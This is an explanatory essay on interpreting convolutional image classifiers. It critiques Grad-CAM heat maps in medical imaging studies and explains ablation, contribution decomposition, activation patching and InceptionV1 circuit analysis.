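Suppose a network has a 50% probability of using the lungs, and 90% of networks that use them produce heat maps highlighting the lungs. If only 10% of other networks produce such maps, seeing one raises the probability to 90%. If 80% of them do, seeing one raises it only to 53%.

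### Choosing a layer because its map looks right

Radiation pneumonitis is an inflammation of the lungs that can follow radiotherapy. In *Explainable AI for Image-Based Auxiliary Assessment of Radiation Pneumonitis*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system to recognise it on CT scans taken three to six months after treatment. Their dataset had 2,399 slices from 46 lung cancer patients, 35 with the condition and 11 without.

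They first trained two networks against each other. One generated artificial CT slices, and the other, the discriminator, learned to tell them from real ones. To decide which of the discriminator's seven convolutional layers should supply features for a classifier, they computed Grad-CAM at all seven and compared the maps by eye. They looked for heat in the chest and lungs, little heat in the background, and a match with suspected signs of pneumonitis. The early maps were diffuse. The maps from the fifth and sixth layers, with grids of 16 by 16 and 8 by 8, looked best, so they took the features from those two layers.

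Four standard classifiers used these features, and a fifth combined their predictions. On 534 slices from ten other patients, the combined system had an AUROC of 0.921 (0.5 is chance) and an accuracy of 87.1%. Always answering "no pneumonitis" would have been 77% accurate.

Lee and colleagues chose these layers partly because their maps showed heat in the lungs, so citing that heat as evidence that the network uses the lungs would be circular. If each of seven maps independently had a 30% chance of showing lung heat whether or not the network used the lungs, the chance of finding at least one such map would be $1 - 0.7^7$, or 92%. Maps from neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which lowers the figure, but choosing the best-looking map still makes lung heat much less informative. Lung heat was also more likely because software had already blacked out the scanner bed and everything else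 outside the body, leaving less background to attract heat.

It is also unclear whether the maps concern pneumonitis. Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image influence a chosen score, and the only score the study describes for the discriminator is its rating of whether a slice is real or generated. A map for that rating would show what makes a slice look real, while the diagnosis comes from the separate classifiers.

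Lee and colleagues had no expert outlines of the affected tissue, so they call their heat maps qualitative and leave layer-by-layer ablation to future work. They also suggest that the maps could show clinicians which regions contributed to a prediction, but that claim would need separate evidence.

Comparing maps by eye is still a reasonable way to narrow down the layers when building a classifier, as long as the final choice is based on performance. For example, the researchers could have trained the same classifier on each of the 21 possible pairs of layers and compared the results on a separate set of patients. To support a claim about focus, they could choose a layer using one group of patients and measure the lungs' enrichment in another group, with an untrained network for comparison. This would show where the heat lies, but not whether the diagnosis depends on those regions.

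A small study of multiple sclerosis shows how much a map's appearance can depend on the layer. In *Multi-layer backpropagation of classification information with Grad-CAM*, Hong and Zhang (2021) trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 on MRI scans from 19 people with the disease and 19 without. The networks sorted slices into two forms of the disease and a healthy class with accuracies of 93% and 95%. These figures may be too high, because the abstract describes splitting the data after adding altered copies of the images and doesn't mention keeping each person's slices together.

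Hong and Zhang then made maps for one patient. The maps from layers in the last block marked distinct regions of the brain. VGG-19's map from the last convolution of the previous block had so little heat that they found it hard to interpret. They preferred the last convolutional layer partly because its maps were easier to read.

The network, the patient and the answer were the same throughout. The nearly blank map doesn't mean that the layer held no useful information. Like the SimUnet, this network has no skip connections, so everything the last block used had to pass through that layer.

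### Heat on the tumour when the network could not predict

Li, Correia and Ung (2026), in *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence*, made heat maps for networks that succeeded at their task and ones that failed. They used 164 scans from 124 patients who had had surgery for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each scan combined seven types of MRI image.

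They trained a separate three-dimensional ResNet-18 for each of four yes-or-no questions. The main question was whether a suspicious area was a returning tumour or pseudo-progression, a treatment reaction that looks similar. The others were whether the patient received radiotherapy, whether the tumour's MGMT gene carried a chemical mark that helps predict the response to chemotherapy, and whether the patient died within 18 months of the scan. All four networks started from the same weights, which the researchers had trained on another collection of brain scans taken after surgery.

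They tested each network on patients it had not seen, using five-fold cross-validation, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

| Question | Scans with an answer | AUROC (standard deviation across seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Returning tumour or pseudo-progression | 164 | 0.935 (0.014) |
| Radiotherapy given | 128 | 0.658 (0.039) |
| MGMT mark present | 99 | 0.532 (0.082) |
| Death within 18 months | 139 | 0.514 (0.027) |

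The last two results are indistinguishable from chance. The radiotherapy result is also less useful than it looks, because nearly all the patients with a recorded treatment date had received radiotherapy before the scan, so the network may just have detected the treatment's after-effects.

Li and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional block to check that the predictions came from the tumour area and not from distant brain tissue, the skull or scanner artefacts. In their examples, the heat lay on the tumour and its surroundings, even for the questions the networks could not answer. They concluded that a plausible map doesn't guarantee useful predictions.

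One likely reason is that the networks received only a block of 96 by 96 by 96 voxels centred on the tumour, so there was little else to mark. Their shared starting weights may also have made them respond to similar tissue. Li and colleagues did not measure the tumour's enrichment within the block, so it's hard to know how much of the pattern needs further explanation.

The maps for the failed networks could still be faithful. A network that can't reliably predict survival still computes a score, and that score may depend on the tumour. Heat on the tumour therefore can't show that a network has found medically useful information there.

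Li and colleagues also retrained the network for the main question with three of the seven image types set to zero. These three measure blood flow and the movement of water in tissue. The AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.864, which shows that they contained information that helped with the diagnosis. The heat maps could not establish this.

### Accurate networks with implausible maps

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a three-dimensional ResNet-50 with the Medical Slice Transformer (MST), which extracts features from each slice and then combines them. The study used both networks to detect breast cancer and torn knee cartilage on MRI and to classify lung nodules on CT as malignant or not.

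A radiologist with five years of experience rated 50 randomly chosen maps per network for each task, without knowing which network had produced them. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted the slices containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

| Task | Network | AUROC | Right slice | Lesion's core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ResNet | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
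| Breast cancer | MST | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung nodules | ResNet | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Lung nodules | MST | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee cartilage | ResNet | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee cartilage | MST | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Of the ResNet's 150 maps, 37 marked the right slice and none marked the core, although the network did well on two of the three tasks. It may have used the lesions without the maps showing this clearly, because they came from the last convolutional layer, where a coarse grid can spread heat over many slices. Or it may have relied partly on other tissue. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

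Müller-Franzes and colleagues describe the transformer's maps as better explanations. The maps were clearly better at locating lesions, but the study didn't test whether they were more faithful. It also compared two different kinds of map, because the transformer's came from its attention weights and the ResNet's from gradients. Only one radiologist rated the maps, so the study couldn't measure how much experts would agree.

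Training can also make maps more plausible without clearly making them more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients to distinguish three types of brain tumour. They trained a second version with the added goal that flipping or cropping an image should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way.

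The extra goal raised the tumour's region share from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the pointing game score from 27.2% to 36.0%. But tests of whether the hot pixels affected the answer gave mixed results. The maps did better on the test that restored the hottest pixels first, worse on the one that removed the hottest pixels first, and the same on the one that removed whole regions.

For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, yet the hottest point fell on the tumour in less than 13% of cases. A coarse map can easily miss a small tumour, but the network may also have used other clues. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

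Covering the relevant anatomy is a more direct test. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For all five, the networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images with only the lungs left. Some evidence can lie outside the lungs, particularly for an enlarged heart. But a radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 conditions in images without the lungs, so the networks probably used clues that a doctor would not.

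Plausible maps can also pass stricter tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compares a map's overlap with the diseased area to its overlap with shifted and random boxes, checks the map against radiologists' outlines, and covers 256 image patches one at a time to see which affect the answer. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every medical vision-language model examined failed at least one.

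### Using maps to find shortcuts

The best defence of heat maps is that they can reveal a network's mistakes, even if they can't prove that it works properly. A well-documented case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

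Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). A network could therefore do well on the combined images by recognising where each came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. Its heat maps, made with a version of CAM, marked a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray.

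The maps suggested how a network might recognise the hospital, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia would use that information. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network had an AUROC of 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the figures were 0.899 and 0.641. The network had learned to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia, which didn't help with the Indiana images.

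Covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 cells in a map were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues also found that X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department had inverted colours and distinctive text, but noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Other studies have used maps to spot gross errors. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system* (2025), a study of eye photographs, the maps highlighted mainly the eyelids until the researchers removed the eyelids from the images. But finding a shortcut is harder when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They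 tested four gradient-based methods, but not Grad-CAM.

The maps usually marked the tag and the stripes when these were present, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. They also marked the tag for networks that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw maps but had not been told about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty networks. Those who had been told did not clearly reject them either, giving the faulty networks a median rating of 3 out of 5 and the normal ones a 4.

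*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations do contain significant information about unknown shortcuts. The two results are compatible, since a statistical method may detect differences that people miss. Still, people inspecting maps by eye have good reason to investigate strange heat but can take little reassurance from plausible heat. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* uses Grad-CAM this way, to look for obvious problems, and warns that it can't rule out shortcuts.

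### Why finding a shortcut does not reveal an order

Researchers can find a shortcut without knowing how the network's layers divide up the work. The experiment by Zech and colleagues would have produced the same result whether the network recognised the hospital in its second layer or its hundredth. But the claim that brain tumour networks narrow their focus in steps needs evidence about how one layer's output affects the next.

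Suppose an early map marks a metal token and a late one marks the lungs. If covering the token changes the pneumonia score, the researcher has found a shortcut. But this doesn't show that the network examined the token first and then the lungs, because a late cell centred on the lungs may still carry information about the token.

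## Testing which parts of a layer change the answer

Researchers can test whether a network uses part of a layer by removing or replacing that part of the layer's output, running the remaining layers and seeing whether the answer changes. This is called ablation, and a heat map only estimates its result. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each hidden unit in ResNet-50 contributed to the network's answer, then removed channels to check whether the calculation had found the ones that mattered.

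### Integrated Gradients at a hidden layer

Their method, CODEC, begins with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image, and let $h_j$ be the response of hidden unit $j$. The unit's contribution to the score $y$ is

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

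In practice, the software moves along the path in small steps. At each step it multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in the unit's response since the last step, and adds the product to a running total. Melander and colleagues used 10 steps and explained the score of the class the network rated highest.

The path can be made by fading in the hidden layer's responses along a straight line, or by fading in the image, in which case the earlier layers determine how the responses change. Fading in the image also makes it possible to divide each unit's contribution among the pixels that produced it.

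In both versions, the contributions of a layer that carries the whole signal add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline score:

$$\sum_j C_j = y(x) - y(x_0).$$

Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, in ordinary networks, apart from small errors from using a limited number of steps. Gradient times activation has a similar property only in networks without biases. The extra steps in Integrated Gradients roughly tripled the computing time, to 4.1 hours for 50,000 images and 16 blocks of layers.

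Integrated Gradients also handles units whose effect has levelled off. In the score $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, gradient times activation assigns zero contribution to a response of 2, because the gradient there is zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying by the response of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is how much the score would fall if the unit were removed.

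When a score depends on more than one unit, a unit's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ both respond with 1, and the baseline is 0. The table compares two ways of combining them, each giving a score of 1.

| Score | Contribution of $a$ | Contribution of $b$ | Score after removing $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

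The contributions are identical for the two scores, even though the first requires both units and the second requires only one. Completeness guarantees only the sum of the contributions, so we have to remove a unit to find out whether the network can do without it.

### What changed with depth in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues calculated contributions for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, at blocks throughout the network. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions, leaving one number per channel for each image. Summing discards location, so most of their results concern channels rather than places in the image.

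They measured how unevenly the channels shared the work with the Hoyer index. For a list $c$ of $d$ channel contributions, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert c\rVert_1 / \lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if a single channel does everything. Contributions were sparser than activations at every depth, and they became sparser towards the output. Many channels therefore respond to an image without having much effect on the answer.

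Contributions also have a sign, unlike activations after a ReLU, so a channel can respond strongly and still lower the score. Melander and colleagues added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with a large positive total tended to have a large negative total as well, but this correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that because neighbouring edges and textures are so alike, early channels have to both raise and lower the score to cancel the repetition.

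The shrinking grid may partly explain the trend. Each channel's total is a sum over 3,136 cells in ResNet-50's first blocks and 49 in its last. With thousands of cells of mixed sign, any strong channel will tend to have both large positive and large negative totals. Repeating the test on an untrained ResNet-50, which has the same grid sizes, would show how much of the trend comes from training.

### Removing the channels behind one class

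CODEC's second stage looks for groups of channels that contribute together. It uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of small additional network that Ahmed and colleagues trained on a layer's responses. Here the input is the list of contributions $c$, and the autoencoder rebuilds it as

$$\hat c = Dz.$$

Each column of $D$ is a mode, a fixed pattern of weights over the channels. The numbers in $z$, called loadings, are the strengths of the modes for one image. A threshold sets weak loadings to zero. Melander and colleagues used three times as many modes as channels and kept only positive contributions. The modes accounted for about 85% of the variation on average.

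The autoencoder was trained without class labels, yet many modes were strong mainly for one class, such as pandas. In the middle layers, these modes matched classes better than modes built from activations.

The analyses so far are attribution, because they left the network unchanged. The two-unit example shows why a unit's contribution can't replace an intervention, although Melander and colleagues call it "a direct causal measure". They did intervene in two other tests. For each class, they found the best-matching mode and either removed its most heavily weighted channels (ablation) or kept only those (preservation).

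For the class "black widow", the selected channels came from the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. A similar test on all dog breeds together removed the network's ability to classify dogs.

Across the 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified the important channels more reliably than modes built from activations, and removing fewer channels was enough to destroy the network's accuracy on a class. This is good evidence that contributions are a better guide to what the network uses. But Melander and colleagues drew their test images from the same validation images they used to match modes to classes, so a separate test set would give a fairer idea of how well the selection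 works.

The tests became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which Melander and colleagues interpret as a possible shift in how the network represents meaning. If the 16 blocks are numbered from 0, as in their supplement, the grid also shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 at block 7, and the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024. The jump may therefore be due as much to the architecture as to a new stage of recognition.

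### Amplifying and silencing filters

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested filters in both directions. They mainly wanted to build a system that lets people look up facts about a network's components in plain language. To check whether the filters the system retrieved mattered, they used a small network with three convolutional layers and 224 filters, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

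The researchers first tested sufficiency, or whether boosting the filters could produce a given answer. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, they chose eight filters associated with the target class and multiplied the filters' responses by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the network switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1. They then tested necessity by setting a class's eight filters to zero on images that the network had classified correctly.

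| Test | Selected filters | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification: answer switched to the target | 76.3% of trials | 6.7% of trials |
| Removal: loss of accuracy | 38.3 points | 3.6 points |

The choice of filters mattered. The best rule took only filters whose strongest association was with the target class. Selecting by association alone gave a success rate of 58.9%. In the removal test, the gap between selected and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 34.7 with eight, so the network spread each class over several filters. Deer were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points. The paper gives the size of this test as 100 images per class in one place and 1,000 in another.

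Amplification is weaker evidence than removal because it creates responses far outside the normal range. Chouman and colleagues describe one first-layer filter with an average response between 0 and 0.31. Multiplying by 70 raises the top of that range to almost 22, and the later layers were not trained to handle such values.

Extreme amplification can also make a filter that normally has little effect change the answer. Suppose a filter normally adds 0.1 to the "dog" score, and "cat" is ahead by 5. If the later layers respond in proportion, multiplying the filter's output by 70 adds another 6.9 and the answer becomes "dog". Removing the filter lowers the "dog" score by only 0.1, so the answer remains "cat". The amplification shows that the filter can push the network towards "dog", but not that the network relies on it to recognise dogs.

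Amplifying random filters seldom produces the chosen answer, so the 76.3% isn't meaningless. But the result depends on the settings. After Chouman and colleagues searched for better settings for 25 resistant pairs, 88 of the 90 pairs switched. A fair comparison would require the same search for the random filters.

Removal can also produce unusual activations. Zero is common after a ReLU, but it may be rare for a filter that responds to almost every image.

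Both studies changed whole channels at every position. If a channel responds to light grey tissue in both the heart and the lungs, removing it shows that the network needs the channel, but not whether it needs the response in the heart, the lungs or both.

### Replacing one region at one layer

Activation patching can test one part of a network at a time. It overwrites some of the network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The overwritten part can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). It could also be all the channels at the feature-map cells that cover an organ.

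Replacing a layer's features with features from another image is usually better than setting them to zero. If accuracy falls after features are removed, the network may have lost evidence or may have received an unfamiliar input. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) reduces this ambiguity by copying features from a paired image, which is generated to resemble the original but belong to another class.

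For a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Choose the regions, layers and score in advance, and convert the outline of each region to the grid of each layer.
2. Pair each patient who has pneumonia with a healthy donor of the same age and sex, X-rayed on the same machine, and align the two images.
3. Run both images through the network and save the responses at layer $l$.
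4. In the patient's responses, replace the cells of one region with the donor's.
5. Run the remaining layers and record the new score.
6. Repeat this for every region, layer and pair of patients.

If $A$ and $A'$ are the patient's and the donor's responses, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 inside the region $R$ and 0 outside, the altered layer is

$$\tilde A^k_{ij} = (1 - m_{ij})\,A^k_{ij} + m_{ij}\,A'^k_{ij}.$$

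The effect of the replacement, as a fraction of the difference between the two people's scores, is

$$E_l(R) = \frac{f_l(\tilde A) - y(x)}{y(x') - y(x)},$$

where $f_l$ is the part of the network after layer $l$. Suppose the patient's score is 3 and the donor's is −1. If replacing the lung cells lowers the patient's score to 0, the effect is 0.75. The fraction becomes unstable when the two scores are close, so the pairs should have clearly different scores.

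*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) illustrates the matching well, although it patches an attention head rather than a region. The model predicts galaxies' redshift, a measure of their distance. Each donor galaxy had the same redshift as the recipient but differed in the property under test. The study also replaced the head's output for each of 320 galaxies with that galaxy's own saved output, and the predictions stayed exactly the same. This test is a simple way to catch programming errors.

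Other controls would estimate how much damage the replacement does by itself. Researchers could use a second donor with pneumonia in the same place, or replace a region of the same size elsewhere in the body.

### Comparing the effects with heat maps

Region shares and replacement effects can't be compared directly, because heat from gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a region to zero. If the patient and the donor have identical hearts, replacing the heart does nothing, however hot it is on the map. The matching estimate uses the difference between the two sets of responses:

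$$\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\sum_k g^k_{ij}\,\big(A'^k_{ij} - A^k_{ij}\big).$$

Researchers can compare this number with the measured change in the score for each region and layer. Grad-CAM's version would use the channel's average gradient in place of $g^k_{ij}$. If the estimates shift from the heart to the lungs between layers but the measured effects don't, the shift comes from the estimation method.

The measured effects can also contradict an early heat map. In a network without skip connections, anything a late layer uses from the lungs has to pass through the early layers. At a very early layer, where receptive fields are small, that information is still in or near the lung cells. If the network relies on the lungs, replacing those cells should change the answer, even if the early map highlights only the heart. The map's low values over the lungs would then be an error, not evidence that the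 network starts using the lungs only in later layers.

A large effect at an early layer doesn't mean that the layer made the decision, because a small early change can grow as it passes through the later layers. In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) replaced channels in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network with the same channels computed from a copy of the image that they had altered slightly to fool the network. Replacing just three of the 16 channels could cut accuracy by 98 percentage points, while most other sets of three had little effect.

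A claim about successive steps needs a further test. Researchers could replace the heart cells at layer 5, then restore the lung cells at layer 10 to their original values. If the answer recovers, the heart's influence passed through the lung cells at layer 10. *X-Edit* (2026) adds noise to an image in a medical vision transformer, restores one layer's output at a time and measures how far the correct answer recovers. Because it restores the output for the whole image, it can locate an influential layer but not an influential organ.

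### Mixed features, leakage and skip connections

Combining two people's features can produce a layer that no real image would produce. Filters that cross the border of the replaced region receive features from one person's heart and another's lung, and may respond to the mismatch. Careful matching reduces this problem, and the comparison using the donor with the same disease shows how much of it remains.

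Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used this control on a convolutional network trained to find cheese in a maze. They replaced the activations of 11 channels that tracked the cheese with those from another maze. The network's preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% roughly indicates how much of the effect was unrelated to the cheese's position.

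Receptive fields cause a different problem, because a lung cell may hold information about the heart. In the four-cell example, the score of 4 came entirely from one heart cell, but averaging moved a third of it into a lung cell. Suppose the donor has zeros everywhere. Replacing the heart cells before averaging lowers the score from 4 to 0. Replacing them after averaging lowers it only to 4/3, and replacing the lung cells instead lowers it to 8/3, even though the original and the donor have identical lungs.

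A replacement experiment can therefore mislead in the same way as a heat map, by making the lung look important. One remedy is to make a donor image that differs from the patient's only in the heart. If replacing the features in the lung cells with the donor's changes the answer, those cells must carry information from the heart. Repeating this with a donor that differs only in the lungs would separate the information's source in the image from its location in the layer.

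Skip connections can hide an effect by carrying the original information around the replacement. Melander and colleagues found that removing an attention or MLP layer from one block of a vision transformer reduced its performance by only about 10%, because the skip connection still delivered the previous block's output. In a ResNet, researchers should replace features after the skip connection has rejoined the main path.

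*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) includes a deliberately misleading case. One unit encodes whether a handwritten digit is large, but the output depends on the digit only through a separate route. Changing the unit has no effect on the answer, even though the answer depends on the information the unit encodes.

An encoder layer in a U-Net sends one copy of its output to the next layer and another directly to the decoder. Researchers can test the claim of staged reasoning by replacing the tumour's features in one copy at a time. If the output changes only when they replace the direct copy, early tumour heat in a network such as the DenseUnet reflects detail for the final outline, not a first step that the middle layers build on.

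### Experiments that come close

Several studies have replaced features at particular places, though not organ by organ and layer by layer. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took photographs of two bird species and swapped single cells between their 7 by 7 feature grids in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. They tried every pair of cells, made the swap that most favoured the second species, and repeated this until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 7.4 swaps when the second species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was similar to the first.

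The exchanged cells lay on the birds 97% of the time, but both cells were near the same body part in only 20% of cases. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) therefore also requires the exchanged cells to show similar parts. Goyal and colleagues note that their method works at any convolutional layer, so it could naturally be extended to compare layers. That comparison would need regions chosen in advance, because a search for the most effective cells will always find some.

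*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) replaces a whole region's features. A ResNet-18 had classified one photograph as a driveway with 69% confidence. Removing the features for "road" did not change the answer, but replacing them with features for "building" changed it to an outdoor apartment building, with 22% confidence. So whether a region seems to matter can depend on what replaces its features.

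Of these experiments, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a test of steps. Each image contained four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer: 0 to 3 meant the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. A sensible procedure is to read the digits and then use the top-left one to select the answer.

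This procedure predicts the answer after any replacement. If the top-left features come from an image where the pointer is 5, the network should switch to the bottom-left digit. Geiger and colleagues replaced quarters of an early layer in a ResNet-18 and compared the network's answers with these predictions. The answers matched 88.8% of the time on the training images, but only 20.6% of the time on test images with digits in positions that the training set had left out. Even without a replacement, the network got none of those test images right. It behaved as though it followed the procedure, but only for familiar combinations of digits and positions.

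The 88.8% match doesn't show at which layer the network recognized the digits, because replacing a quarter of the early layer is much like pasting a different digit into the image. By the receptive-field formula, each cell in that layer depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to give the predicted answers after replacements, which raised the match on test images to 94.9%. In early trials, this training didn't work when they assigned the digits to layers closer to the output.

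## How InceptionV1 builds objects from parts, and whether layers are steps

Replacing a layer's features shows whether the later layers depend on them, but not what those layers do with them. Researchers can find that out by reading the weights that connect one layer to the next. They have done this in unusual detail for InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and the results are the best evidence that a convolutional network computes in stages.

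"Stages" can mean that later layers build their features from earlier ones, as when a network combines wheels and windows into a car, or that the correct answer becomes easier to read from the layers with depth. Neither implies that the network processes regions of the image in order, which the global-to-local account of the brain tumour networks requires. A network can detect wheels and windows everywhere in an image at once.

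### Reading circuits from weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 one channel at a time in *Zoom In*. They call a channel a neuron, and a small group of channels and the weights between them a circuit. A response in an earlier channel raises the later channel's response if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights also have positions within a filter, so they show where a wheel has to be, relative to the rest of the object, to count in favour of a car.

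Their simplest circuit detects curves. Channels in the early layer mixed3b respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each channel prefers a different orientation. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each channel to a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later channel therefore responds when several short pieces of curve line up to form a longer one. Pieces with the opposite orientation reduce its response.

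Olah and colleagues checked this by drawing artificial curves and by rotating photographs until one channel stopped responding and the channel for the next orientation responded instead. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence, because a mistaken explanation would probably not produce a working copy. However, they left many of the smaller weights unexplained.

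A longer circuit, for dog heads, runs across four layers. In three of them, InceptionV1 has separate channels for heads facing left and right, and the two sets inhibit each other at each step. Later channels combine them and respond to a head facing either way. Position matters here too, since some channels detect a head with a neck only if the head is on the correct side.

The network separates the left and right cases before merging them, whereas a cruder method would look for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The order of the layers therefore matters to how this circuit works. But other connections from the parts of the head to the late detectors bypass the left and right channels. Olah and colleagues had also not yet tested their explanation by editing the weights.

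The car detector is in a later layer, mixed4c. It looks for windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the article, lists the car body as a third part. A simplified version with only two parts shows why the weights are so informative. Suppose a window or wheel channel responds with 1 where it finds its part and 0 elsewhere, and the later layer computes

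$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{window above} + \text{wheel below} - 1.5).$$

The car detector outputs 0.5 for a window above a wheel. It outputs 0 for a wheel alone, and also for an upside-down car, because the wheel is above the window. An activation map of the earlier layer would mark the windows and wheels in both upright and upside-down cars. A researcher needs the weights to predict that the detector will respond only to the upright car, and can check that prediction with a photograph.

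### A disputed next step

Olah and colleagues found no pure car channel in the layer after the car detector. The car signal seemed to spread over several channels that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves space, since a network can store two features in the same channels if they seldom occur together. They also described a channel, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such channels make the network harder to trace, because if one with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, a researcher has 25 possible connections to examine.

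Nick Cammarata, one of the original researchers, now thinks the team misread this evidence. He revisited InceptionV1 at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition would require a later channel to read the car signal back out of the supposed dog channels, that no channel does this, and that the circuit is an ordinary case of composition.

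A Chinese news article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that, in the new reading, the "dog" channels detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front activates them, and the signal then goes to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata's team supported this by tracing gradients and removing parts of the circuit. They attribute the earlier mistake to the labeling method, which generates an image that makes a channel respond as strongly as possible. ImageNet has far more dogs than cars, and the generated images tended to turn into dogs.

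Cammarata also reinterprets channel 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. On this reading, it responds to pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it. Olah and colleagues had considered and rejected the idea that cat faces and cars shared some feature.

The dispute exposes a weakness in arguments from weights. Olah explained in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that weights only make sense once the channels they connect have been understood correctly. The weights after InceptionV1's car detector did not change between 2020 and 2026, but new labels for the channels changed the interpretation from superposition to composition. The claim that the network builds a car from windows and wheels doesn't depend on this dispute.

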